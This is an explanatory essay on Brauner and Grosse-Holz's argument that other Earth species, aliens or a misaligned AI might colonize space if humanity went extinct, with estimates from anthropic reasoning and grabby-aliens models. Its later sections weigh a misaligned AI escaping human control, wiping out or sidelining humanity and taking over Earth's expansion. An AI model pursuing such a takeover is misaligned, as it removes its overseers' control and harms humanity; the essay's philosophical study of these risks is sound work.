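# Brauner and Grosse-Holz on who would colonize space if humanity went extinct

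## The argument that extinction would not leave the universe empty

People who care about the far future often rank reducing the risk of human extinction among the most important things anyone can do, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. How bad that loss would be depends on how good the later generations' world would have been. It also depends on what would happen without them, which is easier to overlook.

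Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in part 2.1 of their essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that the universe might not stay empty if humanity went extinct. Another species from Earth, an extraterrestrial civilization, or an AI that had escaped human control might colonize space, and the result would probably be worse by our standards than a human expansion. If so, even someone who dreads humanity's future in space has some reason to want humanity to survive.

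The essay appeared on December 9, 2018 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the work, but the authors present the views as their own. Brauner came up with the article and its arguments, and both authors structured and wrote it. He had trained in medicine and, according to OATML's *Jan Brauner*, his profile at an Oxford machine learning group, later did a doctorate there and researched AI safety. Grosse-Holz has a background in biology and, according to CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*, a conference biography, leads AI safety at the EU AI Office. Two years after publication, one of the authors told a reader in the forum comments that they had not worked on the subject since.

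### Moral assumptions and terms

Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what happens over the coming billions of years matters morally, and that people should aim to satisfy their reflected preferences, meaning the moral preferences they would hold after an idealized process of reflection. This process can differ between people. One person might want to become far more intelligent and spend millions of years in philosophical discussion first, while another might keep their present intuitions and only learn more facts, such as facts about the nature of consciousness. "Our lights" refers to these reflected preferences, whatever they turn out to be, rather than to the opinions people hold today.

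Most of the essay is also consequentialist, meaning that Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge an action by the state of the world it brings about. In parts 1.1 and 1.2, where they estimate the value of humanity's own future, they also assume that the welfare of sentient beings makes a state of the world good or bad, and that welfare adds up. Two beings with the same welfare count for twice as much as one, no matter when they live. An extra happy life makes the world better, and an extra miserable one makes it worse. Part 2.1 assumes less, because a person whose reflected preferences concern something other than welfare can still prefer one colonized universe to another.

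Disvalue is anything that makes the world worse, above all suffering. On a disvalue-focused view, preventing disvalue matters much more than creating value. Someone who holds this view may dislike the prospect of space colonization even if most of the resulting lives would be happy.

The essay focuses on space colonization because of how expected value works. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The reachable universe, the region that probes sent from Earth could ever reach given cosmic expansion, is enormous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving humanity has one chance in a hundred of spreading through it, and that a spacefaring civilization would contain a million times as many beings as an Earthbound one. The expected number of beings in space is then about ten thousand times the number on Earth,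 even though humanity would almost certainly stay on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think colonization is "not too unlikely" if humanity survives, so they treat human space colonization as the whole human future and leave the Earthbound case to an appendix. The same reasoning applies to any species that might come after us. A civilization of intelligent rodents that never left Earth would add very little to the expected value, while one that settled the galaxies could add as much as humanity.

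Successors are any non-human agents who would colonize space if humanity did not. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that successors' preferences could be parallel, orthogonal or anti-parallel to ours. Suppose that on reflection we would want a certain class of beings to live in freedom. Successors with parallel preferences would want the same, those with orthogonal preferences would not care about those beings, and those with anti-parallel preferences would want them unfree. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider an exact reversal of our preferences much less likely than indifference, because there are so many possible preferences. Indifference can still do great harm, as it did when people built factory farms because they wanted meat, without wishing the animals ill.

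### The term that simple estimates leave out

Suppose someone has settled on an estimate of the human future, good or bad. It is tempting to read the value of preventing extinction straight off that estimate. The correct sum has another term:

*value of preventing extinction = value of the human future − value of what follows extinction*

The two sides of the equation are equal only if what follows extinction has zero value, as it would if the universe stayed empty of everything we care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume this throughout part 1 and drop the assumption at the start of part 2. They also warn that the subtraction is a simplification that understates the value of reducing extinction risk, because it ignores other long-term benefits of that work.

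Some made-up figures show how much the omitted term can matter. Suppose the human future is worth −10. If extinction leaves nothing behind, preventing it is also worth −10, and a person who accepts that figure should not want to prevent it. If what follows extinction is worth −4 in expectation, preventing extinction is worth −6, which is less bad. If what follows is worth −15, preventing extinction is worth +5, and the same person should want to prevent it, although the estimate of humanity's own future is unchanged.

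One author restated the point in the forum comments after a reader objected that the essay's optimism about the human future rested on shaky guesses about the welfare of digital minds. The author agreed that this part was speculative, had never given it much weight, and thought the arguments from part 2 onward were more robust. The value of reducing extinction risk differs from the value of the future, so doubt about one need not apply fully to the other.

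Other writers have made the same correction and drawn different conclusions from it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, a later post, quotes a 2015 remark by Brian Tomasik, who writes on the reduction of suffering, that if extraterrestrials were certain to colonize our region in our place, it would be less obvious whether humans should try to. It also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote in 2023 that preventing extinction would in that case change how someone uses the resources of interstellar space, but not whether anyone uses them. The post itself suggests that if successors would take most of the same resources and do about as well with them as humans, then preventing extinction achieves little for the long term, and effort should go into making a human civilization better. The extra term can therefore lower or raise the value of survival, depending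 on how successors compare with us.

### The premises of part 2.1

The argument takes up only a few paragraphs in the essay. As a list of premises it runs as follows.

1. Some life on Earth would probably survive human extinction.
2. In the hundreds of millions of years left on Earth, that life might give rise to a technological civilization that colonizes space. Extraterrestrials, whether they exist already or arise later, might also colonize our corner of the universe, or more of it than they otherwise would.
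3. Agents who can colonize space will have tools powerful enough to shape the world according to their preferences.
4. Our reflected preferences depend partly on being human, for example on human culture or on the biological structure of the human brain. They therefore probably overlap more with the preferences of humanity's descendants than with those of another civilization.
5. So colonization by successors would probably be worse, by our lights, than colonization by humanity's descendants.

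Brauner and Grosse-Holz note exceptions to premise 1 in a footnote. Some cosmic catastrophes, some forms of nanotechnology and a misaligned AI could destroy the rest of life on Earth along with humanity, leaving no other species to take humanity's place. Premise 2 describes only what "might" happen, and how probable that is remains a large question of its own.

In part 1.2, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue for premise 3 from the history of technology. Better tools have made it easier both to help others (calling an ambulance takes less effort than carrying an injured stranger home) and to do harm. A spacefaring civilization would have much more of this power, and might hold it over beings who have none, such as farmed animals or digital minds built to perform tasks. Such beings could outnumber the powerful many times over. Their fate would depend on what the paper calls other-regarding preferences,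 which are agents' wishes about the world even where it does not affect them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that economic and political systems today often produce results that don't match what individual people want, but reply that future agents will probably have better tools for settling disagreements and reaching compromises. If that reply is too hopeful, it matters less whose preferences prevail, and the gap between humans and successors narrows.

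Premise 4 is about how far another civilization's aims would be from our own reflected preferences. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say we can only guess whether that civilization would be more or less compassionate or cooperative than ours. Even a perfectly peaceful species might devote whole galaxies to projects that would seem pointless to us.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz separately consider misaligned AI, meaning AI outside human control that pursues goals its makers would not endorse. An AI that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space itself, so colonization would not have to wait for evolution. The AI might create many digital minds as tools, and if its values were unrelated to ours, it would probably not care how those minds fared. The paper classifies this kind of colonization inconsistently. An early footnote counts any colonization that originates from human civilization as "(post-)human",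 even if an AI that has escaped human control carries it out, but part 2.1 treats colonization by such an AI as an alternative to human colonization.

An AI takeover can belong on either side of the subtraction, depending on the risk being reduced. Preventing a lethal pandemic preserves a human future that might still include an AI takeover. For someone trying to prevent the takeover itself, the AI is humanity's successor, and the universe it would create is the alternative to the human future.

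### Ana and Chris

Brauner and Grosse-Holz invent two people to show who should change their mind. Ana, a future pessimist, thinks the expected value of human space colonization is negative, while Chris, a future optimist, thinks it is positive. Suppose both accept that successors would do worse than humans.

Ana used to think that extinction would leave the universe empty, with no value but no suffering either. She now has to accept some chance that it would lead to a universe full of successors. She would like that even less than a human future, which she already considers worse than an empty universe. She should therefore see efforts to prevent extinction as less bad than she did before. If successors are likely enough and bad enough, she should see those efforts as good.

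What Chris should conclude is less clear, because a future worse than a good one may be fairly good, worthless or terrible. If successors would fill space with misery, extinction would be worse than he had supposed, and he should be keener to prevent it. If their universe would be good but less good than ours, some of the value he feared losing would come about anyway, and he should be a little less keen. If he thinks their universe would be exactly neutral, he has no reason to revise his estimate, although Ana still has reason to revise hers about the same successors.

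Brauner and Grosse-Holz note in a footnote that successors with preferences unrelated to ours might produce very little that we value or disvalue. Ana would then rate their universe close to zero, and it might even be less bad than the human one. They maintain that a pessimist would still expect it to be somewhat worse than an empty universe, so Ana's view should shift in the same direction as before, but by less. When a reader raised the possibility of non-human civilizations in the forum comments, one of the authors agreed that it mattered but did not try to summarize the implications, saying they were "somewhat complicated" and depended quite a bit on the reader's values.

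Part 2.1 of the essay covers what successors would add to the universe, and part 2.2 covers disvalue that may already exist there and that surviving humans could relieve. Part 1.3 discusses option value, the benefit of leaving wiser descendants to decide whether to colonize space at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly compare these considerations under a moral view they construct to be as hostile as possible to their thesis, one that is strongly disvalue-focused, almost closed to revision, and unlike most other people's. They think some considerations favour survival even on that view, and they put the gains in global stability and cooperation first, then the relief of existing disvalue, then the threat of worse successors, and option value last.

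## How likely other species or aliens are to take humanity's place

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the variable *p* for the probability that someone else eventually colonizes space, but they don't estimate its value. Their one adjustment is that *p* can be lowered because latecomers would probably reach less of the universe. They link to a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed inputs) of the size of this effect, but the essay does not give the inputs.

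The argument requires an estimate of *p*, because successors who will almost certainly never exist can hardly change the case for human survival. Earth's history is evidence of how likely another species here is to take humanity's place. For extraterrestrials, the main evidence is that we have seen no sign of them.

### Another species from Earth

The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, but it is slowly brightening and will make Earth uninhabitable long before then. Tristan Cook, who models alien civilizations in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), puts the remaining habitable time at roughly one billion years. Other figures range from 500 million years, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz use elsewhere in their essay, to two billion.

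A new species that started colonizing space much later than humanity would still lose little of the volume it could reach, because cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach slowly. For a civilization that spreads at half the speed of light, the Center on Long-Term Risk calculates that a delay of 100 years loses about 0.0000019 percent of that volume. At that rate, a species that set out 500 million years from now would still reach about nine-tenths of what humanity could. Whether such a species would evolve at all therefore matters more than how late it would start.

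One way to guess is from the last mass extinction, since humans arrived about 66 million years after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Suppose that intelligent species appear at a constant rate after such a disaster, with an average wait twice as long, 132 million years. The chance that none replaces humanity within a billion years is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05 percent.

The problem with the 132-million-year figure is that it rests on one case. Nobody could have observed a case that turned out differently, because a planet where intelligence never evolved has no one to study its history. The inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved only by great luck would find the same sort of record as those of an ordinary one.

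The "hard steps" model allows for this kind of luck. It treats the path from dead matter to civilization as a series of steps, some of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Center on Long-Term Risk gives the origin of life as a possible example, with the same small chance of happening each year. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance of completing it within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/a), which is close to *t/a* when *a* is much larger than *t*. A planet may get only one chance to pass some other steps.

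The simulated world that best fitted our observations had five hard steps, each with an average wait of 75 billion years. If surviving life on Earth still had one such step ahead of it, its chance of completing the step within a billion years would be about 1.3 percent. With two steps left, the chance of completing both would be below one in ten thousand. In the dinosaur calculation, replacement was nearly certain over the same billion years. The results differ only because the calculations make different assumptions about which steps remain.

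It is hard to tell how much more evolution another species would need to build a technological civilization. Chimpanzees share an ancestor with us that lived only millions of years ago, so they already have nearly everything evolution took four billion years to produce. High intelligence served humans extremely well, and only one species would need to evolve it again. But complex animals have lived on Earth for more than half a billion years, and as far as we know only one lineage built a technological civilization, even though for most of that time there were no humans to crowd out competitors. This suggests that the remaining steps are not easy, but we can't tell from it whether they typically take hundreds of millions of years or hundreds of billions.

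A new intelligent species would also have to survive its own dangerous technologies and then choose to leave Earth. With made-up chances of 70 percent for evolving, 80 percent for surviving and 50 percent for leaving, *p* from this source is 28 percent. Even if the chance of replacement were 90 percent, there would still be a 10 percent chance that no one would colonize space after human extinction, which is an enormous expected loss for anyone who thinks the human future would be enormously good.

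The answer also depends on what killed humanity. Suppose that over the next century an engineered pathogen that spares other species has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, and a 15-kilometre asteroid, which would also kill every land vertebrate heavier than 25 kilograms, has a 0.01 percent chance. If only human extinction counts, the pathogen is 100 times as dangerous. But if intelligence never returns in 70 percent of cases after the pathogen and 95 percent after the asteroid, the chance of a permanent loss is 0.7 percent from the pathogen and 0.0095 percent from the asteroid, which makes the pathogen about 74 times as dangerous. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a catastrophe that also destroys much of the biosphere deserves somewhat more weight than its chance of ending humanity alone would suggest.

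Humanity is also harder to wipe out than it may seem. A disaster that killed 99 percent of people would leave around 80 million alive, more than the population of the Roman Empire. They would know about crop rotation and have our stockpiles, so they would probably rebuild. An asteroid violent enough to kill them too would devastate other animals far more thoroughly than the one that killed the dinosaurs. A pathogen that infected only humans could kill everyone and leave chimpanzees unharmed, so the gap between the two cases may be wider than the one between 70 and 95 percent.

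### The empty sky

The Milky Way is old enough for a civilization to have spread throughout it already. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart pointed out that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives his upper limit as two million years, which is still a tiny part of the age of the universe. Yet nobody has seen any sign of such a civilization, despite the billions of promising stars. This apparent conflict is called the Fermi paradox.

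The conflict usually comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven quantities to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy:

*N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L*

In order, these are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of Earth-like planets around each of those stars, the fractions of such planets that develop life and then intelligence, the fraction of civilizations that we could detect, and how long they last. Astronomers know the first few fairly well, but nobody knows how often life begins.

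In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg's short account, aleph.se's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attributes it to overconfidence about the probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the chance of life on a suitable planet is either one in a thousand or one in 10^30, and we think the two equally likely. The average is about one in two thousand, so a galaxy with ten billion suitable planets should contain five million living ones on average. But there is still a 50 percent chance that we are alone, because the average comes almost entirely from the higher estimate.

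The same thing happens with the real equation, where uncertainty about the origin of life spans many orders of magnitude. According to Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), multiplying the best guesses gives a chance of less than one in a million billion billion billion that we are alone in the galaxy, but carrying the uncertainty through the calculation gives a chance of one in three. Center on Long-Term Risk reports that when Sandberg and his colleagues modelled the scientific uncertainty, they found a 38 percent chance of there being less than one civilization in the observable universe. It is therefore not very surprising that we see no sign of aliens, and the alien part of *p* could easily be near zero.

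### Reasoning from our own existence

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden started from similar estimates of how life and intelligence arise but reached a very different result from Sandberg and his colleagues. They draw no special conclusion from the fact that we exist, whereas Finnveden examines what follows if we treat it as evidence.

He starts with the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random draw from all possible observers, and so favour worlds that contain more observers in your position. If civilizations arise once per 10^20 stars, any very large region of space holds ten billion times as many civilizations like ours as it would if they arose once per 10^30 stars. The assumption therefore multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second by ten billion. It would favour one civilization per 10^10 stars even more, but the observable universe,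 with about 10^22 stars, would then contain a trillion civilizations, and at least one should have arrived by now. The absence of visible aliens therefore limits how high the estimate can go.

The full calculation concerns *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilization able and willing to cross between galaxies. Finnveden begins with a spread of values covering hundreds of orders of magnitude, which he deliberately centres on life being extremely rare. He then counts the planets whose civilizations could have reached the Milky Way by today at 80 percent of the speed of light, about *N* = 1.74 × 10^16. The chance that none of them did is (1 − f)^N, which practically rules out any *f* above 10^−15 and hardly affects values below 10^−20.

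Next he weights each value by the number of copies of us it implies, which rises roughly in proportion to *f*. Where the starting distribution is fairly flat, the combined weight is about

*f × (1 − f)^N*

which peaks at *f* = 1/N, or nearly 6 × 10^−17. At the peak, we should expect about one civilization to have arisen close enough and early enough to have reached us. Civilizations are about as common as they can be without making the empty sky a strange coincidence. The peak also explains why the starting guesses matter so little. If there were ten times as many habitable planets in every era, *f* would come out ten times smaller and the density of civilizations would stay the same.

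Finally, Finnveden simulates how civilizations spread through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years. The sphere contains about 400 billion galaxies, which he represents by 100,000 random points. Civilizations appear at a rate based on *f* and planet formation, and spread at 80 percent of the speed of light. The simulation runs until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang, when hardly any planets are still forming. He then compares when a civilization first colonizes each point with when probes from Earth would reach it.

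Averaged over the plausible values of *f*, humanity would reach only about 5 percent of the reachable universe before any other civilization. If humanity never left Earth, other civilizations would eventually take 64 percent of that territory, and 36 percent would stay empty. The 64 percent matters for *p* because it is the share of humanity's territory that others would take.

The figure ranges from roughly 50 to 80 percent, depending on the assumptions. Timing has the largest effect. If habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop quickly on them, the fact that we haven't seen aliens is stronger evidence against them, and the figure falls to 49 percent. If planets formed late and civilizations develop slowly, many civilizations have yet to appear, and it rises to 81 percent. If probes never stop to regain speed, it falls to 51 percent. In reply to a reader, Finnveden gave a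 wider range of 30 to 95 percent and said one of his main uncertainties was whether travel between galaxies is possible.

He also sets aside worlds in which hardly any civilization ever leaves its own star system. The self-indication assumption makes such worlds more probable, because they can contain many civilizations like ours without any of them arriving here. But humanity would also be very unlikely to colonize space in these worlds, so they have little bearing on who would do it in our place.

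### The choice of theory

The Center on Long-Term Risk model can show how much of this disagreement is about astronomy. It describes "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they occupy. It accounts for hard steps, the lifetimes of different stars and the chance that the early universe was hostile to life. Cook ran it with three starting views, from bullish (few hard steps, many civilizations) to bearish (many hard steps, few civilizations), and under several theories of how to reason from our own existence.

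One of these is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random draw from the existing observers in some chosen group. This favours worlds where our situation is typical, but extra civilizations elsewhere don't make a world more probable merely by adding observers. Another is anthropic decision theory, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but has you choose as if you were deciding for all your copies at once. Your choices then count for more in worlds with more copies of you if you care about total welfare, but not necessarily if you care about average welfare.

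The table gives the resulting credence that we are alone in the observable universe, given that we see no grabby civilizations. The figures in the two rows for anthropic decision theory are weights for making decisions, not probabilities.

| Theory | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
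| Anthropic decision theory, average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| Self-sampling among civilizations that have not yet expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Self-sampling among all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Moving from the bullish to the bearish view changes the self-sampling figures by less than 30 percentage points. Switching from self-sampling to self-indication, with the same observations, lowers the balanced figure from 85 percent to almost zero. Astronomical observations cannot settle which theory is right, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

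Astronomy still matters to someone who accepts self-sampling. Red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, can burn for trillions of years. If their planets can support advanced life, most civilizations should appear in the very distant future, so it is odd that we appeared this early. Grabby civilizations would explain our early appearance, because they would fill the universe and leave no room for later civilizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk finds that anyone certain that red dwarf planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations in the region we could affect, even under self-sampling. Robin Hanson and his colleagues concluded in 2021 that self-sampling points to such civilizations in any case, but Cook could not reproduce their result.

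A later comparison uses both models to estimate the share of humanity's resources in space that other civilizations would take if we never used them. Its conservative figure is the 64 percent already described, from Finnveden's simulation. Its best guess is about 84 percent, read from Cook's graphs.

Both figures assume that our exact copies' choices count as part of our influence. Evidential decision theory supports this because it judges an act by everything the act is evidence for, including what identical agents elsewhere will do, while causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. For a strict causal decision theorist who gives no extra weight to worlds with more copies, the comparison gives a share of at most 1 percent on Finnveden's starting estimates and at most 50 percent on Cook's. The 1 percent figure is largely due to Finnveden's starting assumption that life is extremely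 rare, which hardly mattered once he weighted worlds by copies. A causal decision theorist who accepts the self-indication assumption as a rule about probability can still believe that aliens are common, so rejecting evidential decision theory does not by itself lower *p*.

Other civilizations might arrive much later than we would, when some resources have already decayed. Stars like the Sun, for example, burn out in about ten billion years. The comparison includes a speculative adjustment for this decay, which lowers the 84 percent to about 79 percent.

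Neither model includes another species from Earth, which would raise the total. Suppose such a species has a 30 percent chance of colonizing space after human extinction, and aliens would otherwise take 64 percent of our share. If the two are independent, 0.7 × 0.36, or about 25 percent, of our share would stay empty, and successors would take the other 75 percent. Someone who thinks we are probably alone and puts the alien share at 1 percent would get about 31 percent instead of 75, nearly all of it from the other Earth species.

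## Whether successors would be worse than humans

If successors would do as well with the universe as humanity's descendants, it would make little difference to the far future which of them colonized it. The argument holds only if successors would do worse on average.

### The argument from shared humanity

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect successors to do worse because the preferences we would hold on reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, which a species from another star would not share. For example, perhaps we would care about friendship on reflection because we descend from apes who lived in groups and needed one another. If so, our descendants would probably build a world with friendship in it, but the descendants of a solitary, octopus-like animal might see no point in friendship.

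Several readers of an early draft disagreed, imagining that their reflected preferences would not depend on anything specifically human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer in a footnote that this depends on the process of reflection a person chooses. Someone who only learned more facts would keep most of what biology and culture gave them. Someone who deliberated for millions of years might lose much of it, and aliens who deliberated as long might reach the same preferences.

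Whether successors would be worse than humans depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. If any sufficiently intelligent being can discover moral truths, aliens can too. Maxime Riché's 2025 post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Finnveden's remark that people who reject such truths have a reason to prefer a human civilization, since other humans are more likely to share their values. Finnveden adds that goals might converge to some extent anyway. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that moral truths exist and thinks that discovering them would not be enough to change behavior, since many brilliant people know that farmed animals suffer and still eat meat.

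This argument is also in some tension with the essay's optimism about humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents who care about moral reflection to come closer to our reflected preferences, because they will be more intelligent, know more and have longer to think. An alien civilization that could cross space would have the same advantages. To the extent that reflection leads different agents to agree, it matters less whether humans or aliens do the reflecting.

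If agreement on values comes mainly from a shared starting point, humans keep their advantage only while their descendants stay near that point. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that human values might drift at random, and that digital minds could drift especially fast because they would lack the limits that the physical brain sets on human cultures. After a million years, our descendants might be nearly as foreign to us as aliens. The argument is strongest if reflection does not make different species' values converge and human values do not drift far. Both conditions are plausible but uncertain, so the expected human advantage is smaller than the contrast between humans and aliens first suggests.

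### What indifferent successors would do

Indifferent successors, such as an AI that wants only to make paperclips, might create a universe that looks nearly neutral to us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that such an AI has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips. Anyone hoping for a wonderful human future would still lose almost everything they hoped for, but someone who mainly fears suffering might be relieved.

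Whether that relief is justified depends on how much suffering indifferent agents would cause. Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a critical reply to the essay in 2021, accepts that civilizations with unfamiliar values would tend to create less disvalue as well as less value, but he doubts that they would create much less disvalue. If, as many people think, a very good world needs several things together, such as happiness, freedom and real relationships, a civilization is unlikely to produce them all by accident. But a mind in severe pain is bad whatever else the world contains, and a civilization could create vast numbers of such minds just by building workers that learn through something like pain. Indifferent successors might therefore create very little of what we value and still cause a great deal of suffering.

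Tomasik argues that humans might cause more suffering than aliens even if humans are kinder, because our descendants would tend to build and simulate minds like their own. They might simulate wild nature for its beauty, run experiments on simulated animals or keep simulated pets. These minds would be more likely to be sentient than the ones a random alien civilization would run. But the same tendency could also produce more happiness. A commenter on *Parfit Singer Aliens*, a forum post, suggests that our descendants might even have kinds of experience that no other intelligent species would have, in which case nobody else could replace them.

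### Evidence from a single species

DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides in human history. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to humans in general and, partly, to other animals. They have also committed the genocides of the 19th and 20th centuries and expanded factory farming exponentially. He cites the primatologist Richard Wrangham's 2019 finding that humans show more proactive aggression (planned rather than provoked violence) than any other primate.

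All of this is about humans, but the argument depends on how humans compare with their possible successors. We have observed only one species that might colonize space, so we can't tell whether factory farming is a peculiarly human failing or something most industrial civilizations go through. The same difficulty arises with aggression. Wrangham thinks language allowed our ancestors to conspire against violent hotheads and execute them, which left a species that is calm from day to day but good at organized killing. DiGiovanni notes that if aliens tend to evolve along similar lines, neither our planned violence nor our everyday calm sets us apart.

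DiGiovanni has similar doubts about impartiality, the willingness to give strangers' interests the same weight as those of one's own group. If evolution favoured altruism because cooperation was advantageous, and reasoning then widened its scope, aliens might care about suffering roughly as much as we do. Joseph Henrich's work on the psychology of Western societies (2020) suggests that impartial values depend heavily on particular cultures. That would make them less likely to appear elsewhere, which favours humans. But those cultures may have grown out of economic conditions that other civilizations would also meet, and humans could also lose values that depend on a particular culture. DiGiovanni concludes that no argument on either side is likely to be robust. He thinks this uncertainty arguably favours working to improve the quality of future lives over trying to raise or lower the probability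 of extinction.

In a 2015 passage that Riché quotes, Tomasik asked what would happen if another species from Earth replaced humans. He wrote that bonobos might be more compassionate than humans, but chimpanzees might be much less so, "not to mention killer whales". He thought a replacement would probably be less compassionate on balance, because humans value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more.

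He makes a similar case about aliens, based on the observation that humans seem far more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He suggests that parental care and trade helped make us so, but admits that any technologically advanced civilization would presumably share some of these influences. This weakens the case considerably, because a species that can build spacecraft is not an average animal and may be unusual in the same ways we are.

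Simon Knutsson, another writer on suffering, suggested to Tomasik that a species has to stop fighting itself before it can colonize space, so species that succeed might be more peaceful than humans. Tomasik replied that a species could also keep order through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to its own group but not to outsiders. It could then colonize space and still be less compassionate than present-day humans.

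### The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis

Riché argues that because we know so little about aliens, we should expect them to do about as well as us. His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a spacefaring human civilization would create about as much expected value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations would. He starts from the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that humanity is typical unless we have evidence to the contrary.

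In a later post, *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, he argues that the evidence would have to be strong, because we know so little about how a civilization's origins affect what it does in the far future. Suppose humans are twice as compassionate as the average civilization, but there is only a 5 percent chance that this affects what their descendants do. If the human future would be twice as good in that case and no better otherwise, it is 5 percent better in expectation.

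Riché also argues that spacefaring civilizations are likely to resemble one another. He focuses on the values of the individuals who shape each civilization's expansion. On Earth these might be the ten most influential people in AI, or the top ten thousand if power is spread more widely. To reach that position, they have to win a long series of contests, first between forms of life, planets and species, and later between regions, states, companies and individuals. He expects the winners elsewhere to be mostly carbon-based, land-dwelling social animals that are good at learning from one another. He also expects kinship, reputation and repeated dealings to favour cooperation on other planets, as they do on Earth. He claims that aliens' values vary less than people tend to assume, not that they would match ours exactly. He does not review the arguments against his view.

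One weakness is that most of these pressures explain cooperation between parties who can help or punish each other. A farmed animal can't return a favour or damage anyone's reputation, and a digital mind built to obey might be just as helpless. Humans went through all of Riché's contests and still built factory farms. Other winners might treat such beings better or worse than we do, and the contests give little reason to expect either. If powerless beings greatly outnumber everyone else in the future, how they are treated is the most important difference between humans and their successors.

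The best objection is to the assumption that humanity is typical. We are judging civilizations by our own reflected preferences, which grew out of one of them. Someone guessing which of a million households cooks food most to their taste has a good reason to pick the one they grew up in, even if they know nothing about the others. Riché accepts that his hypothesis could fail in this way if we cared only about our own precise values, alien values varied much more than human ones, and humanity managed to build AI that carried its values out. The last condition is especially doubtful, and if humanity loses control of its AI, the future may not reflect human values any more than an alien civilization would.

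### Misaligned AI as the successor

A misaligned AI that wiped out humanity could colonize space itself, so this case requires no guesses about life on other planets. But not every such AI would. Riché's list of things that might stop a civilization from expanding includes an AI that can destroy its makers but lacks the ability or motivation to spread through space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that nearly all moral views would most likely prefer a future inspired by human values to one run by an AI with arbitrary values. They refer readers elsewhere for the full discussion, but other parts of their essay suggest two reasons. First, some of humanity's descendants would probably share at least part of any common moral view and devote resources to it, whereas an AI with arbitrary goals would serve that view only by accident. Second, digital minds built as tools would probably fare worse under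 such an AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that most of these minds' suffering could be avoided without losing much productivity, so even slight concern for them would prevent much of it, but an AI with unrelated values would probably lack even that concern.

These reasons are stronger for views that value good things than for views concerned only with suffering. Tomasik expects that a generally intelligent paperclip maximizer would also do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures, and would need robots to run its mines and factories. He thinks some such AIs would cause much more suffering than a human-friendly AI and others less, especially those that aim to minimize something, such as cancer. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering in expectation.

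DiGiovanni cites that essay when he guesses, very tentatively, that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Human control would not guarantee that suffering is avoided. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists both misaligned AI and AI aligned with flawed human values as sources of large-scale suffering, the latter because it could make our present neglect of other beings permanent.

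### Two ways to count an AI takeover

The essay is inconsistent about whether an AI takeover counts as part of the human future. If it does, the argument from shared humanity doesn't apply to that part, because the AI need not have anything like a human culture or brain.

Some illustrative numbers from Tomasik show how much the choice matters. Suppose that colonization under human values would cause suffering worth −0.5, colonization by aliens would be worth −1, and an empty universe would be worth zero. If humans were sure to stay in control, their expansion would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of aliens coming in their place was above 50 percent. Now let *Q* be the chance that a rogue AI, or some other force without compassion, takes control of Earth's expansion and does as badly as aliens would. The value of expansion from Earth is then

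*−1 × Q − 0.5 × (1 − Q)*

With *Q* at 50 percent this comes to −0.75, so the chance of aliens now has to be above 75 percent. The 64 percent from Finnveden's simulation, if we treat it as a probability, lies between the two thresholds. Someone who accepts these numbers would reach opposite conclusions about preventing a deadly pandemic, depending on whether they included the risk that the surviving humans might lose control of AI.

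Someone trying to prevent the takeover itself would compare the AI at −1 with humans at −0.5. Preventing the takeover then gains half a unit, and the chance that aliens would fill an empty universe doesn't matter. But if the AI would cause no suffering at all, preventing the takeover would lose half a unit. The result therefore depends on how much suffering the AI would cause, which Tomasik leaves open.

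A takeover need not involve extinction either. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps humans alive as we have kept giant pandas alive. The AI would then decide what happened in space.

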